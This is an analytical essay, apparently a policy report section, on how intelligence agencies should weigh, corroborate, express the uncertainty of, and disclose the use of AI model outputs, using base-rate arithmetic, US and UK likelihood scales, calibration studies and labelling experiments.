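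A model can also influence which evidence agencies collect. Hughes and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a biased model leads to the collection of similarly biased data and then gives its own predictions higher confidence scores. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of photographs of innocent sites, and one such flag prompts collectors to take 20 more photographs of the site. The chance of at least one further false flag is 64 per cent, even if the errors are independent. In practice, the same odd-looking building would probably cause repeated false flags, and an analyst might mistake them for mounting evidence.

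Public reporting has a similar weakness. An article in Small Wars Journal describes adversaries flooding open sources with AI-generated images, videos and text that misrepresent or invent people, places and events. Five websites reporting a missile convoy may all have copied one fabricated post. Analysts need to trace the story to whoever first published it and ask how that person could have known.

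Better citations make this tracing easier, though even a complete citation can lead to a forgery. On 2 December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on citing public and commercial information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. Federal News Network reported that the standard also covers services that use AI, and MeriTalk describes it as a response to the explosive growth of open-source data.

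Human sources can make the same errors as a model. An agent who sees an inflatable decoy launcher from the road may report it as real in good faith. The most useful corroboration often comes from a different kind of evidence, because an army that can make a convincing decoy may not also fake the crew's radio traffic, fuel deliveries and maintenance records.

### How much a second source adds

Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 industrial sites are weapons sites, but that the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group instead of 99. On average it flags 9.5 weapons sites and 499.5 innocent ones, so only about 1.9 per cent of flagged sites are weapons sites.

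Odds make it easier to add more evidence. Before screening, there is 1 real site for every 999 innocent ones. The model flags 95 per cent of real sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones, so a flag is 19 times as likely at a real site as at an innocent one. Multiplying the initial odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 19 to 999, which is the same 1.9 per cent probability.

Suppose that agents report suspicious activity at 40 per cent of real weapons sites and 4 per cent of innocent ones, whether or not the model has flagged them. An agent's report then has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds that a flagged site is real to 190 to 999, a probability of about 16 per cent. Agents would report suspicious activity at about 4 of the real sites on the model's list and 20 of the innocent ones.

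A second model's agreement adds much less support if it shares most of the first model's errors. Suppose the second model also classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. If its errors were independent of the first model's, its agreement would raise the chance that a flagged site is real to about 27 per cent. If the models share most of their errors, the second might flag 96 per cent of the real sites on the first model's list and 64 per cent of the innocent ones. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raise the chance to about 2.8 per cent.

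| Evidence about a site | Likelihood ratio of the added evidence | Chance that the site is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.1 per cent |
| One model flags it | 19 | 1.9 per cent |
| A second model with largely shared errors also flags it | 1.5 | 2.8 per cent |
| One model flags it and an agent reports activity | 10 | 16 per cent |
| Two models with independent errors flag it | 19 | 27 per cent |
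| One model flags it and two independent agents report activity | 10 for each agent | 66 per cent |

The last row shows how much counting a source twice can inflate the figure. If both agents' reports came from the same person by different routes, the correct figure would be 16 per cent, but an analyst who missed the connection would arrive at 66 per cent.

These figures depend on assumptions that an agency could rarely confirm. Nobody knows how many of the sites are real. If 100 were real instead of 10, a flagged site would have a 16 per cent chance of being real, or about 66 per cent if one agent also reported activity there. The figures also assume that the agent's likelihood ratio holds among flagged sites. A harmless factory with armed guards and a double fence might look suspicious to both the model and the agent. If agents reported activity at 20 per cent of the innocent flagged sites,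 the ratio would fall to 2, and with 10 real sites the chance after both a flag and a report would be only 3.7 per cent.

A lack of corroboration is much weaker evidence. In this example, agents never report on 60 per cent of the real sites, so their silence about a flagged site lowers the chance that it is real only from 1.9 to 1.2 per cent. An agency that discarded every uncorroborated flag would lose almost 6 of the 9.5 real sites that the model found. It therefore makes more sense to require corroboration for a firm judgment than for further investigation.

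### The cost of checking, and patterns only a machine can find

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that corroborating AI outputs by hand could take long enough to erode the time saved. How serious this is depends on the task. If an analyst needed two hours to look for other evidence on each of the 509 flagged sites, the work would take about 1,000 hours, or more than half a working year. Doing the same for all 10,000 sites would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years, so the model would still save most of the work. It would save much less when summarising 40 reports, since confirming every claim could take longer than reading the reports.

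Agencies can save effort by doing the quickest checks first. A search of existing agents' reports might immediately pick out the 24 flagged sites with some support. Analysts could examine those in detail and leave the others on a watch list. They could also limit the full search for independent evidence to findings that support a key judgment, since a wrong label on a site that no assessment mentions does little immediate harm.

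The British study suggests that AI could do some of the corroboration by comparing intelligence reports with open sources. This is promising where the sources are independent. For example, a model could compare an agent's account of a missile convoy with thousands of local traffic reports faster than any person. But if it matches the account to an article that drew on the same agent, it will report support that does not exist. An analyst would still need to trace the origins of the best matches.

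Urgent warnings are harder to deal with, because a warning that an army will fire missiles tonight is useless tomorrow, and Directive 203 requires analysis to arrive in time for readers to act on it. In a crisis, Directive 206 allows an agency to issue a product without its full sourcing information, but the agency must reissue it with that information within 30 days. This allowance covers only the citations, so the first version should still make clear if the analyst has no second source. A commander might reasonably disperse aircraft on an uncorroborated warning, because they are easy to move back, but wait for more evidence before ordering a strike.

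Another objection is that people cannot confirm patterns that only machines can see. Participants in the British study valued AI for finding trends too complex for people to detect, so a strict demand for corroboration could exclude the insights that justify using AI. To address this, Hughes and colleagues recommend using black-box systems earlier in the process and seeking interpretable support before a high-stakes decision. They also advise against risking an opaque model where an explainable method could fully answer the question.

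Analysts can corroborate a model's conclusion instead of the pattern behind it. Suppose a model examines millions of customs records and finds that the combined purchases of 14 small companies resemble those of a uranium enrichment programme. Nobody can follow the calculation. But if the conclusion is right, the goods must be going to a site that probably draws a lot of electricity and employs people with unusual skills. Collectors can look for such a site. If they find one where the model predicted, that would strongly support the conclusion, because the prediction came before the evidence.

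When a model flags a suspected covert weapons plant, analysts looking for corroboration may find nothing, either because the state has hidden the plant well or because the model is wrong. The model's past record then matters. If independent evidence had later confirmed 40 of its last 50 leads, an analyst would have good reason to take the next one seriously even without a second source. For covert weapons programmes, a record like that could take decades to build.

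Hughes and colleagues also expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes part of everyday life. Familiarity might make officials more comfortable with a flagged site, but the chance that the site was real would still be 1.9 per cent unless the model or the other evidence improved.

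## Expressing a model's uncertainty in an assessment

Britain and the United States both have official scales for expressing probabilities in words. If an analyst calculates that a site flagged by a model has a 1.9 per cent chance of hiding a weapons plant, the minister who reads the assessment will probably see "remote chance" instead of the number. A second scale describes how well founded the judgment is. A model's own score belongs to neither scale, so the analyst has to work out how much evidence the score provides before choosing any words.

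### The two scales

ODNI's Directive 203 sets the American terms for likelihood. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the British terms, known as the Probability Yardstick.

| American terms | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
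| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

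The American and British scales differ most near the middle. A 42 per cent chance that an army has moved its launchers is "unlikely" in an American product and a "realistic possibility" in a British one, so someone who read both might think the two services disagreed. The American bands share their endpoints, so an 80 per cent chance can be "likely" or "very likely". The British bands have gaps, so no term covers 78 per cent or an even chance. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments are not based on quantitative data, and a number would make them look too precise.

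Confidence concerns the basis for the likelihood judgment. Under Directive 203, it may depend on the judgment's logic and evidence and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI does not define confidence levels. A paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU), with information up to April 2019, reports that most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria. All gave the most weight to source quality, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to use "moderate" by default.

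ODNI prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to NIU, senior readers had found such sentences confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, ordered that the two be stated separately in the President's Daily Brief and in National Intelligence Council products. The 2015 version of Directive 203 extended the rule to all agencies.

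Statements of likelihood and confidence have to be consistent with each other, even when they appear in separate sentences. NIU gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then reports low confidence in that judgment. NIU calls this nonsensical because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. An analyst could easily make the same mistake by copying a model's score of 0.97 for a blurred photograph.

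In Britain, PHIA defines analytical confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations of a likelihood judgment. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low using an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence. PHIA's public guidance does not ban combining the likelihood and confidence scales in one sentence. In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) also expects a judgment to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong.

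Analysts may use these scales less often than the rules suggest. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of American assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that "likely" in an American product may not always mean 55 to 80 per cent.

### Why a model's score fits neither scale

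An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, typically gives each label a score between 0 and 1. Suppose it labels a vehicle "launcher" with a score of 0.9. Analysts can read that score as a 90 per cent probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the vehicles it labels "launcher" at 0.9 are launchers.

A common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, calculate by sorting answers into groups with similar stated confidence. For each group *m*, they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

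ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in the group and N is the total number of answers. If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to 100 labels and gets 80 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points. If it assigns 0.6 to another 100 and gets 60 right, that gap is zero, and the overall calibration error is 5 points. The calibration error doesn't show whether the model is too confident or too cautious, so testers also compare its average confidence with its overall accuracy.

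Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability that a single label is correct, and the assessment usually makes a different claim. Suppose a model flags 12 vehicles at a base, each with a 75 per cent chance of being a launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are launchers is about 3 per cent, which is "remote" on both scales. The chance that at least one is a launcher is well above 99 per cent. If the army has parked 12 identical decoys, the errors are not independent and neither figure is valid.

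A score reflects only what the model received, so it is not a measure of analytical confidence either. The classifier's score does not account for an agent's report that the army bought inflatable decoys last year, or for how few photographs of the base exist. Those facts might reduce an analyst's confidence to low while the score stays at 0.9.

Precision and recall describe a model's performance over many cases. Suppose a test contains 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, and the model flags 450 of the launchers and 100 of the others. Its precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, is 450 out of 550, or 82 per cent. Its recall, the share of launchers that it flags, is 90 per cent.

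Both figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the model flags a vehicle. With a higher threshold, the same model might flag 300 launchers and 20 other vehicles. Precision would rise to 94 per cent, but recall would fall to 60 per cent. An assessment that launchers are present depends mainly on precision, but a model with 60 per cent recall misses 40 per cent of launchers, so it provides weak support for an assessment that a base has none.

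### Field data and chains of models

Precision can fall in the field even if the model performs as it did in testing. At the lower threshold, the model flags 90 per cent of launchers and 20 per cent of other vehicles. If only 250 of 1,000 vehicles at real bases are launchers, it will flag 225 of them and 150 others, so its precision will be 60 per cent instead of 82. If 560 of the 1,000 are launchers, precision rises to 85 per cent. The model that screened industrial sites also lost precision because real weapons sites are rare among factories.

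The model may also get worse, for example if the army repaints its launchers. An analyst who sees precision fall from 85 to 60 per cent therefore needs to know whether the vehicles themselves have changed or only the proportion that are launchers. If only the proportion has changed, the analyst can recalculate precision from an estimate of how common launchers are. If the model no longer recognises the launchers, its recall has probably fallen too, and it needs new tests.

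Scores can be even more misleading when one model's output feeds another. For example, the classifier might pass three "launcher" labels to a second model, which treats them as facts and gives a score of 0.95 to the conclusion that a missile unit has deployed. If each label has an 82 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three are right only 55 per cent of the time. If the second model's score is accurate when all three labels are right, the chance that the labels and the conclusion are all correct is about 52 per cent. The conclusion could still be true when a label is wrong, but the 0.95 score does not account for possible errors in the labels.

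Hughes and colleagues list calibration and better ways to quantify uncertainty among the techniques that can limit this compounding. In this example, developers could pass the classifier's scores to the second model along with the labels, so that doubt about a vehicle affects the final score.

### The British scheme for reducing the metrics

British decision-makers have little time and, according to Hughes and colleagues, are expected to take the confidence ratings in an assessment at face value. The study also cites evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, the prime minister during the pandemic, struggled with key terms and statistics. A table of precision and recall at five thresholds would not much help decision-makers who are short of time or unfamiliar with statistics.

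Hughes and colleagues therefore propose simplifying the technical information at each stage, which they call "dimensionality reduction":

1. Analysts obtain the detailed metrics, such as error rates and precision and recall at different thresholds, along with the origin of the model and its training data.
2. They reduce this information to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
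3. They use the two dimensions to generate one "statistical confidence" rating for the overall uncertainty of the model's outputs.
4. The rating contributes to the choice of Yardstick term and to the content of the analytical confidence statement.

The name "statistical confidence" can be confusing because the rating describes a model, whereas analytical confidence describes the basis for a judgment. A model could have a high rating for labelling vehicles and still contribute to a low-confidence judgment about why the vehicles moved.

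### A launcher classifier with an uneven record

Suppose the classifier had 82 per cent precision in tests. Over six months in the field, analysts compare a sample of the vehicles it flags with sharper photographs and find monthly precision of 85, 80, 70, 60, 75 and 80 per cent. The model now flags another vehicle, and nobody has any other evidence about it.

To judge the model's accuracy, the analyst should use the field average of 75 per cent rather than the test result, because the field photographs are more like the new one. The model's consistency looks poor, with a range of 25 points, but much of that variation could be chance if the analysts checked only 20 vehicles a month. With so few checks, a model with a steady precision of 75 per cent would score 60 per cent or less about one month in ten. If they checked 200 a month, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the worst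 month.

The combined rating might reasonably be moderate or low. The evidence supports these likelihood terms:

| Evidence used | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|
| Test precision, 82% | Very likely | Highly likely |
| Field average, 75% | Likely | Likely |
| Worst month, 60% | Likely | Likely |
| Best month, 85% | Very likely | Highly likely |

"Likely" is the better choice on both scales. An analyst who relied on the test result would choose a term one band too high for an average month in the field.

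An American assessment could read: "The vehicle is likely a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single image." Directive 203 would not allow "We have low confidence that the vehicle is likely a launcher," because it combines a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The analyst could add that the model's precision has varied between 60 and 85 per cent. Precision measures the model's performance, not the likelihood of an event, so the rule probably would not bar it from the sentence about confidence. Putting it in a third sentence avoids the question.

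A British analyst could call the vehicle "likely" to be a launcher and rate confidence in that judgment as low. In an accompanying statement, the analyst would explain that the judgment relies on one image and a model with an uneven record, and that a closer photograph would increase confidence. PHIA's public guidance would also allow the analyst to put the likelihood and the confidence rating in one sentence, though two sentences are easier to follow. The statement could reasonably include the 60 to 85 per cent range, since PHIA's concern about false precision applies less to a measured error rate than to an analyst's judgment.

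Low confidence is appropriate here mainly because the model is the only source. If an imagery analyst also recognised the launcher's distinctive axles and an agent had seen it arrive, the analyst writing the assessment could use a stronger likelihood term and raise confidence to moderate, even though the model's record had not changed.

Graphics need the same care. The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft reform warns that high-quality visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, and calls for dashboards to show uncertainty as text does. A map with 12 identical red launcher symbols would mislead a commander if the model had scored some vehicles at 0.95 and others at 0.55. Directive 203 already applies to the analytic content of visuals, so the map needs to show the difference.

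### What the single rating hides

The written account of the British scheme gives no rule for combining accuracy and consistency into a final rating. If the launcher model's accuracy is moderate and its consistency is low, one office could take the lower of the two and rate the model low, while another that gives accuracy more weight could rate it moderate. Hughes and colleagues also set no numerical thresholds for either dimension, so offices could disagree about the separate accuracy and consistency ratings too. PHIA has an evaluation tool for analytical confidence and could create a similar one for models.

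A rule would make the rating more consistent, but it would remove information that analysts need. A model whose precision falls steadily from 85 to 60 per cent has the same average and range as one that improves steadily from 60 to 85. The first may be failing because the army has changed its vehicles, and the second may have benefited from better images. An analyst using this month's output should trust the second model more.

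The rating also combines different kinds of error. A model with high precision and low recall is useful for confirming that launchers are present but poor at showing that they are absent, so it needs a separate rating for each use. It is also unclear how the origin of the training data fits into either accuracy or consistency. If a supplier trained the model on photographs of one country's army, that matters a great deal when analysts apply it to another country's base, even if the model has a perfect record so far.

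Another weakness is that the rating affects both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement. An analyst might lower "highly likely" to "likely" because the model is erratic, then lower confidence from moderate to low for the same reason. NIU identified a similar problem with American confidence levels, because the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence.

Keeping likelihood and confidence separate would reduce this double counting. The analyst could use the model's accuracy in comparable conditions to estimate likelihood, and its consistency and the number of cases checked to judge how firm that estimate is. In the launcher example, the 75 per cent average supports "likely", and the spread of results is a reason for lower confidence. The analyst would have to explain two things instead of one, but readers already receive judgments on both scales.

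The argument for a single rating is that senior readers need something they can absorb quickly, and Hughes and colleagues would let them ask for the technical details. This is a good reason to simplify the final product, but a weaker one for analysts to combine the dimensions before choosing their words, because analysts are the ones who need the distinction.

### Language models that state their own confidence

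A classifier's errors are easy to count because each label is right or wrong, but a language model may return three paragraphs on why a missile unit has moved, with no score. It may also use "likely" in the ordinary sense. If an analyst copies that sentence into an assessment, the reader will take "likely" to mean 55 to 75 or 80 per cent, although nobody has made that estimate. Analysts should therefore replace the model's likelihood terms with their own.

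A model can be asked how sure it is, but the number it gives may not be useful. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which advocates a different kind of model, argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Developers can correct the numbers outside the model, for example by adjusting them against questions with known answers, but the correction may fail when the questions change, as they do in a crisis.

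Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models on six sets of questions, including trivia, logic problems and reading comprehension. The models reported an average confidence of 88 per cent in their preferred answers and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones, so an analyst could not correct the error by subtracting nine points from every confidence figure.

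In one test, researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached, then give the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from American life tables. When the guess had to be within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34 per cent, but the true figure was under 10 per cent. The error was largest on hard questions, and an intelligence question about a closed country is also likely to be hard.

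Calibration also varied with the type of model. Across all versions of the life-expectancy task, models that reason at length before answering reported 53.5 per cent confidence and scored 54.2 per cent, while the other models reported 66.5 per cent and scored 52.8 per cent. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. These results give agencies a reason to measure the calibration of the models they use, on questions like their own.

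Very small models can be much worse at expressing uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were correct. A measure based on the probabilities the models assigned to possible next words was substantially better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An agency that runs its own model could record this measure, but a commercial supplier may not provide the data needed to calculate it.

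Other research suggests overconfidence can be partly corrected. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components, and calibration improved substantially when they intervened on those components. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers its stated confidence to match. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an agency using a closed commercial model would depend on the supplier to apply them.

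For some tasks, an agency could fit a language model into the British scheme by measuring the model's errors. Each month, analysts could take 200 claims from the model's summaries and compare them with the original reports. If the reports supported 184 claims, the model's accuracy would be 92 per cent, and the monthly results would show how consistent it was. This figure would cover only claims the model included, so analysts would have to count important omissions separately.

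Asking the model the same question ten times is a poor substitute for checking its answers against the truth. Ten different answers give the analyst good reason to doubt it, but a model can also repeat the same mistake ten times. "Historic consistency" in the British scheme means a steady record of performance, which only such checks can establish.

The scheme is of little use when a language model explains a foreign leader's motives, because the agency has no known answers against which to check the model's accuracy. ODNI's Directive 505 does not specify how analysts should word a model's uncertainty in such a case. The analyst can still use the explanation as a hypothesis, look for reports that would contradict it, and base both the likelihood term and the confidence level on those reports. A statement in the model's output that it is 90 per cent sure should not affect either.

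## Telling readers that AI was used

The sentence "The vehicle is likely a missile launcher" reads the same whether an imagery analyst or an AI model identified the vehicle, so a minister who wants to know depends on the agency to say. American and British texts differ on when the agency should disclose that AI was used.

### Four thresholds

The White House's 2024 governance framework set the narrowest threshold. It barred agencies from issuing reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that enabled the reader to recognise this, so a faint mark that most readers overlooked would not have been enough. But the ban applied to using AI with the "intent or purpose" of issuing unlabelled analysis, so an agency that left off a warning by mistake could have argued that it had not broken the rule. The rule lapsed in June 2026.

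The notice clause in ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) probably still binds the agencies, and it covers far more products. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by an intelligence agency's AI. The directive largely exempts free public chatbots, so an analyst could rely on a summary from one without having to give this notice.

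ODNI allows agencies not to tell readers that AI was used where operations, security or the protection of sources and methods "prevent notification". The word "prevent" sets a high bar. An agency might have to hide that its model can spot launchers under netting, but it could usually still write that AI contributed. Occasionally even that would reveal too much, for instance if an enemy general believed that no foreign service could process calls in his dialect in bulk. The clause does not require an agency to record its reason for withholding the notice or to get approval.

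In its 2020 principles, the U.S. Intelligence Community promised "appropriate transparency" about its AI methods, applications and uses to the public and to its customers, the people who read its products. The promise is limited by security, technology and the rules on releasing information. It is guidance and isn't tied to any particular product, so an agency could arguably keep it by briefing its regular readers once a year on how it uses translation software.

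Hughes and colleagues recommend that Britain set a threshold for telling readers about AI use that depends on context and on how much AI influenced the judgments. When AI has only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it may complicate the assessment for no benefit. When an error in the AI output could invalidate the assessment, the case for telling readers is much stronger. The people they consulted generally agreed that most final products would need only a statement that AI had been used, because the analyst would already have allowed for the model's limitations. Hughes and colleagues leave the exact threshold to future guidance from the PHIA.

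### Three products under the four texts

Suppose an agency issues three papers on a foreign missile force. The first is an automated report, in which a model finds launchers in a satellite photograph, writes a note and sends it out with no human involvement. The second is an analyst's assessment that launchers have moved north, based on a model's label for one photograph. The third is an analyst's assessment of a new rocket engine, based on 30 technical papers that a model translated.

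| Text | Automated report | Launcher assessment | Engine assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 governance framework (lapsed) | Warning required | Warning required only if the AI finding was the sole basis | Probably no warning |
| Directive 505 | Notice required unless an exception applies | Notice required unless an exception applies | Depends on how much the translations influenced the judgments |
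| 2020 principles | Notice appropriate if security allows | Notice probably appropriate | A general account of the agency's methods may be enough |
| British study | Tell readers, and describe the main limitations | Tell readers | Usually no mention, unless a judgment depends on a doubtful translation |

The launcher assessment shows how much discretion the word "solely" gave the agency. The White House's ban depended on what an analysis was based on, so it could have covered an assessment that a person wrote by hand using only a model's label. But if the analyst also glanced at the photograph, or added a newspaper article about the base, the agency could say that the assessment had a second basis and leave out the warning, even though the label was still the main reason for the judgment.

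"Solely" is also hard to apply to the engine assessment. Machine translations are AI outputs, so an assessment based on 30 of them is literally based solely on AI outputs. Most people would say it is based on the 30 papers. An agency that wanted to avoid labels could say the same of an assessment based on AI summaries, though a summary leaves out much more than a translation does.

"Substantially" in Directive 505 is a better threshold, because adding one weak human source does not remove the duty to disclose. But ODNI did not define the word. If the analyst concluded from one translated phrase that the engine burns solid fuel, the translation substantially influenced the assessment. If diagrams and test figures in the papers pointed to the same conclusion, the translation probably did not. Two agencies could reach opposite answers on the same papers without anyone outside knowing.

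An agency could make the decision more predictable by asking whether a key judgment would change without the AI output. In the earlier example of hidden weapons plants, an agent's report alone gives a site about a 1 per cent chance of being real, and adding a model's flag raises the chance to 16 per cent. The flag moves the judgment up a band on both countries' likelihood scales, so readers should know about it. If independent reports already put the chance at 97 per cent, the same flag would raise it to 99.8 per cent, which is still "almost certain" in British terms, and the agency could reasonably leave the model out of the main text. This test would miss some important uses. If a model ranked the reports, for example, the analyst may never have seen a contrary one, and so can't tell how the judgment would have changed without the model.

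### When one product quotes another

A label on the original product may not reach the final reader. Suppose a defence analyst cites the automated launcher report alongside an agent's account, and a CIA analyst later quotes the defence assessment in a paper for the president. The 2024 ban would have required a warning only on the automated report, because the defence assessment also relied on the agent's account.

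Directive 505 requires notice each time someone receives data that AI substantially influenced, but each agency decides for itself whether the influence was substantial. The defence analyst might decide that the agent's account mattered more than the model's output and leave out the notice. The CIA analyst would then see no sign that a model was used. Even if everyone followed the directive in good faith, the president could unknowingly be relying on a finding that no person had checked.

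The traceability that Directive 505 requires would help an investigator reconstruct this chain later. ODNI also requires AI software, where appropriate and feasible, to carry forward the handling requirements of the data it analyses. Those requirements mostly determine who may see the material and what they may do with it, and they do not obviously include a notice that AI was used. ODNI could fix this by making the notice a marking that stays with a finding, as a classification marking does.

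The form of the notice also affects whether it reaches later readers. A watermark on a photograph is lost when an analyst copies a sentence about the photograph into another document. A few words in the source citation, such as "machine-generated, no human review", would be more likely to be copied along with the sentence. Busy ministers seldom read citations, but the next analyst should, and could then decide whether the minister needs to know.

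The notice clause covers "recipients" without limiting them to Americans, so it appears to protect a British analyst who receives an American product. Once the finding is in a British assessment, whether the label stays depends on British standards. Hughes and colleagues asked at what stage in the reporting chain AI use no longer needs mentioning, but did not identify a fixed stage.

### What agencies have said about labelling

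The clearest public example comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces American intelligence from satellite images and maps. In 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun putting a standard template around every AI-generated product. The template includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 agencies to label such products routinely, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*.

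The template also has a matrix that shows readers what the machine did. It distinguishes automated dissemination from automated "exploitation", which means extracting information from the image. If software only distributed an analyst's finding, the reader has little extra reason for doubt. If a model identified a vehicle as a launcher and nobody looked at the photograph, the reader should probably treat the report as a lead. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software generates these annotations from information about each product, so analysts don't have to remember to add them. If that information is incomplete, the annotations will be too.

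It is unclear which products get the template, and NGA did not release an image of it or its full wording. Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated" and said that no human hands had touched them, but a matrix would serve little purpose if every step were always automatic. He also said that a human may need to double-check the model's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. A label does not replace that check, but a commander can learn from it that the check may not have been done yet.

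Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that NGA was finalising a framework for becoming "an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). More automation would put the template on more products, and readers could become less likely to notice it.

The CIA has been less open about labelling. When Michael Ellis announced the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report in April 2026, he did not say, in the remarks Defense One reported, whether its readers knew how it had been produced. Under Directive 505 they should have known, unless an exception applied. Ellis expects AI coworkers in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. The CIA will then have to decide whether AI substantially influenced a key judgment that a model drafted and an analyst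 rewrote. The risk of anchoring is a good reason to assume that it did, since the analyst may have kept the model's idea even after changing every word.

British practice on labelling is even harder to establish, because outsiders have to infer that a service uses AI at all. Hughes and colleagues kept their study unclassified and so did not discuss how far the assessment bodies already used AI. As late as November 2026, Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* described the intelligence agencies only as "likely" to be using AI for tasks such as summarising and translation.

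### How labels affect trust

Experiments on AI labels have mostly involved news and online comments. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by an average of 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

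The label also made people less interested in the policy, but it had no statistically significant effect on their support for it. If ministers reacted the same way, a label would make them slightly more doubtful of an assessment without changing what they did about it. But ministers may well react differently, because they have advisers to question and much more at stake than someone filling in a survey.

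Wang and colleagues also gave some participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The researchers expected the explanation to strengthen the label's effect, but it made the drop in perceived accuracy smaller. This modestly supports teaching decision-makers about AI before they see labelled assessments. Public awareness of generative AI was low at the time of the study, so the result might be different now.

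How detailed a label is may matter more than whether there is one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 40 people that compared no disclosure, one line about AI use, and a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend tokens to see the source behind an article, and later decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet.

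| Disclosure | Trust in the article, out of 15 | Source checks per 100 articles | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 31 | 50 per cent |
| One line | 10.4 | 42 | 44 per cent |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 46 | 28 per cent |

Detailed disclosure reduced trust in lifestyle articles. For political articles, which are closer to intelligence, readers checked sources significantly more often with detailed disclosure than with none, and their trust scores stayed almost the same. An agency should want roughly this effect from a label. But participants said they had checked a source out of interest in the topic more often than out of concern about trust, so the extra checking is not clear evidence of doubt.

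The study was small, and everyone read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the difference could come from practice or tiredness. Prajod and colleagues excluded six of the 40 participants because they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, although the instructions told everyone to read it. A busy official without such instructions might miss it more often.

A label can also raise trust by mentioning a person. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how people judge faulty arguments. Comments credited to a human received an average trust score of 3.69, compared with 3.39 for a human with AI, 3.06 for AI with a human, and 2.93 for AI alone. Comments with no stated source scored 2.83, a difference from the AI label small enough to be chance, so the AI label did not reduce trust compared with no label in this experiment. The higher scores for human involvement are a concern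 for agencies that write "reviewed by an analyst" on their products, because readers may trust the phrase even if the review was cursory.

None of these experiments tested people who read intelligence assessments. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) did involve 32 intelligence analysts, who made 2,544 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated, but it did not test their reactions to a label. The closest evidence on readers is still the British exercise, in which senior officials questioned AI findings unusually hard.

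A useful label would make readers doubt wrong findings more than right ones, so measuring average trust is not enough. Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that the label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, as Prajod and colleagues recount. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers assuming that AI had written the whole item without human supervision. A label that specifies what the model did and who checked its work might prevent this assumption.

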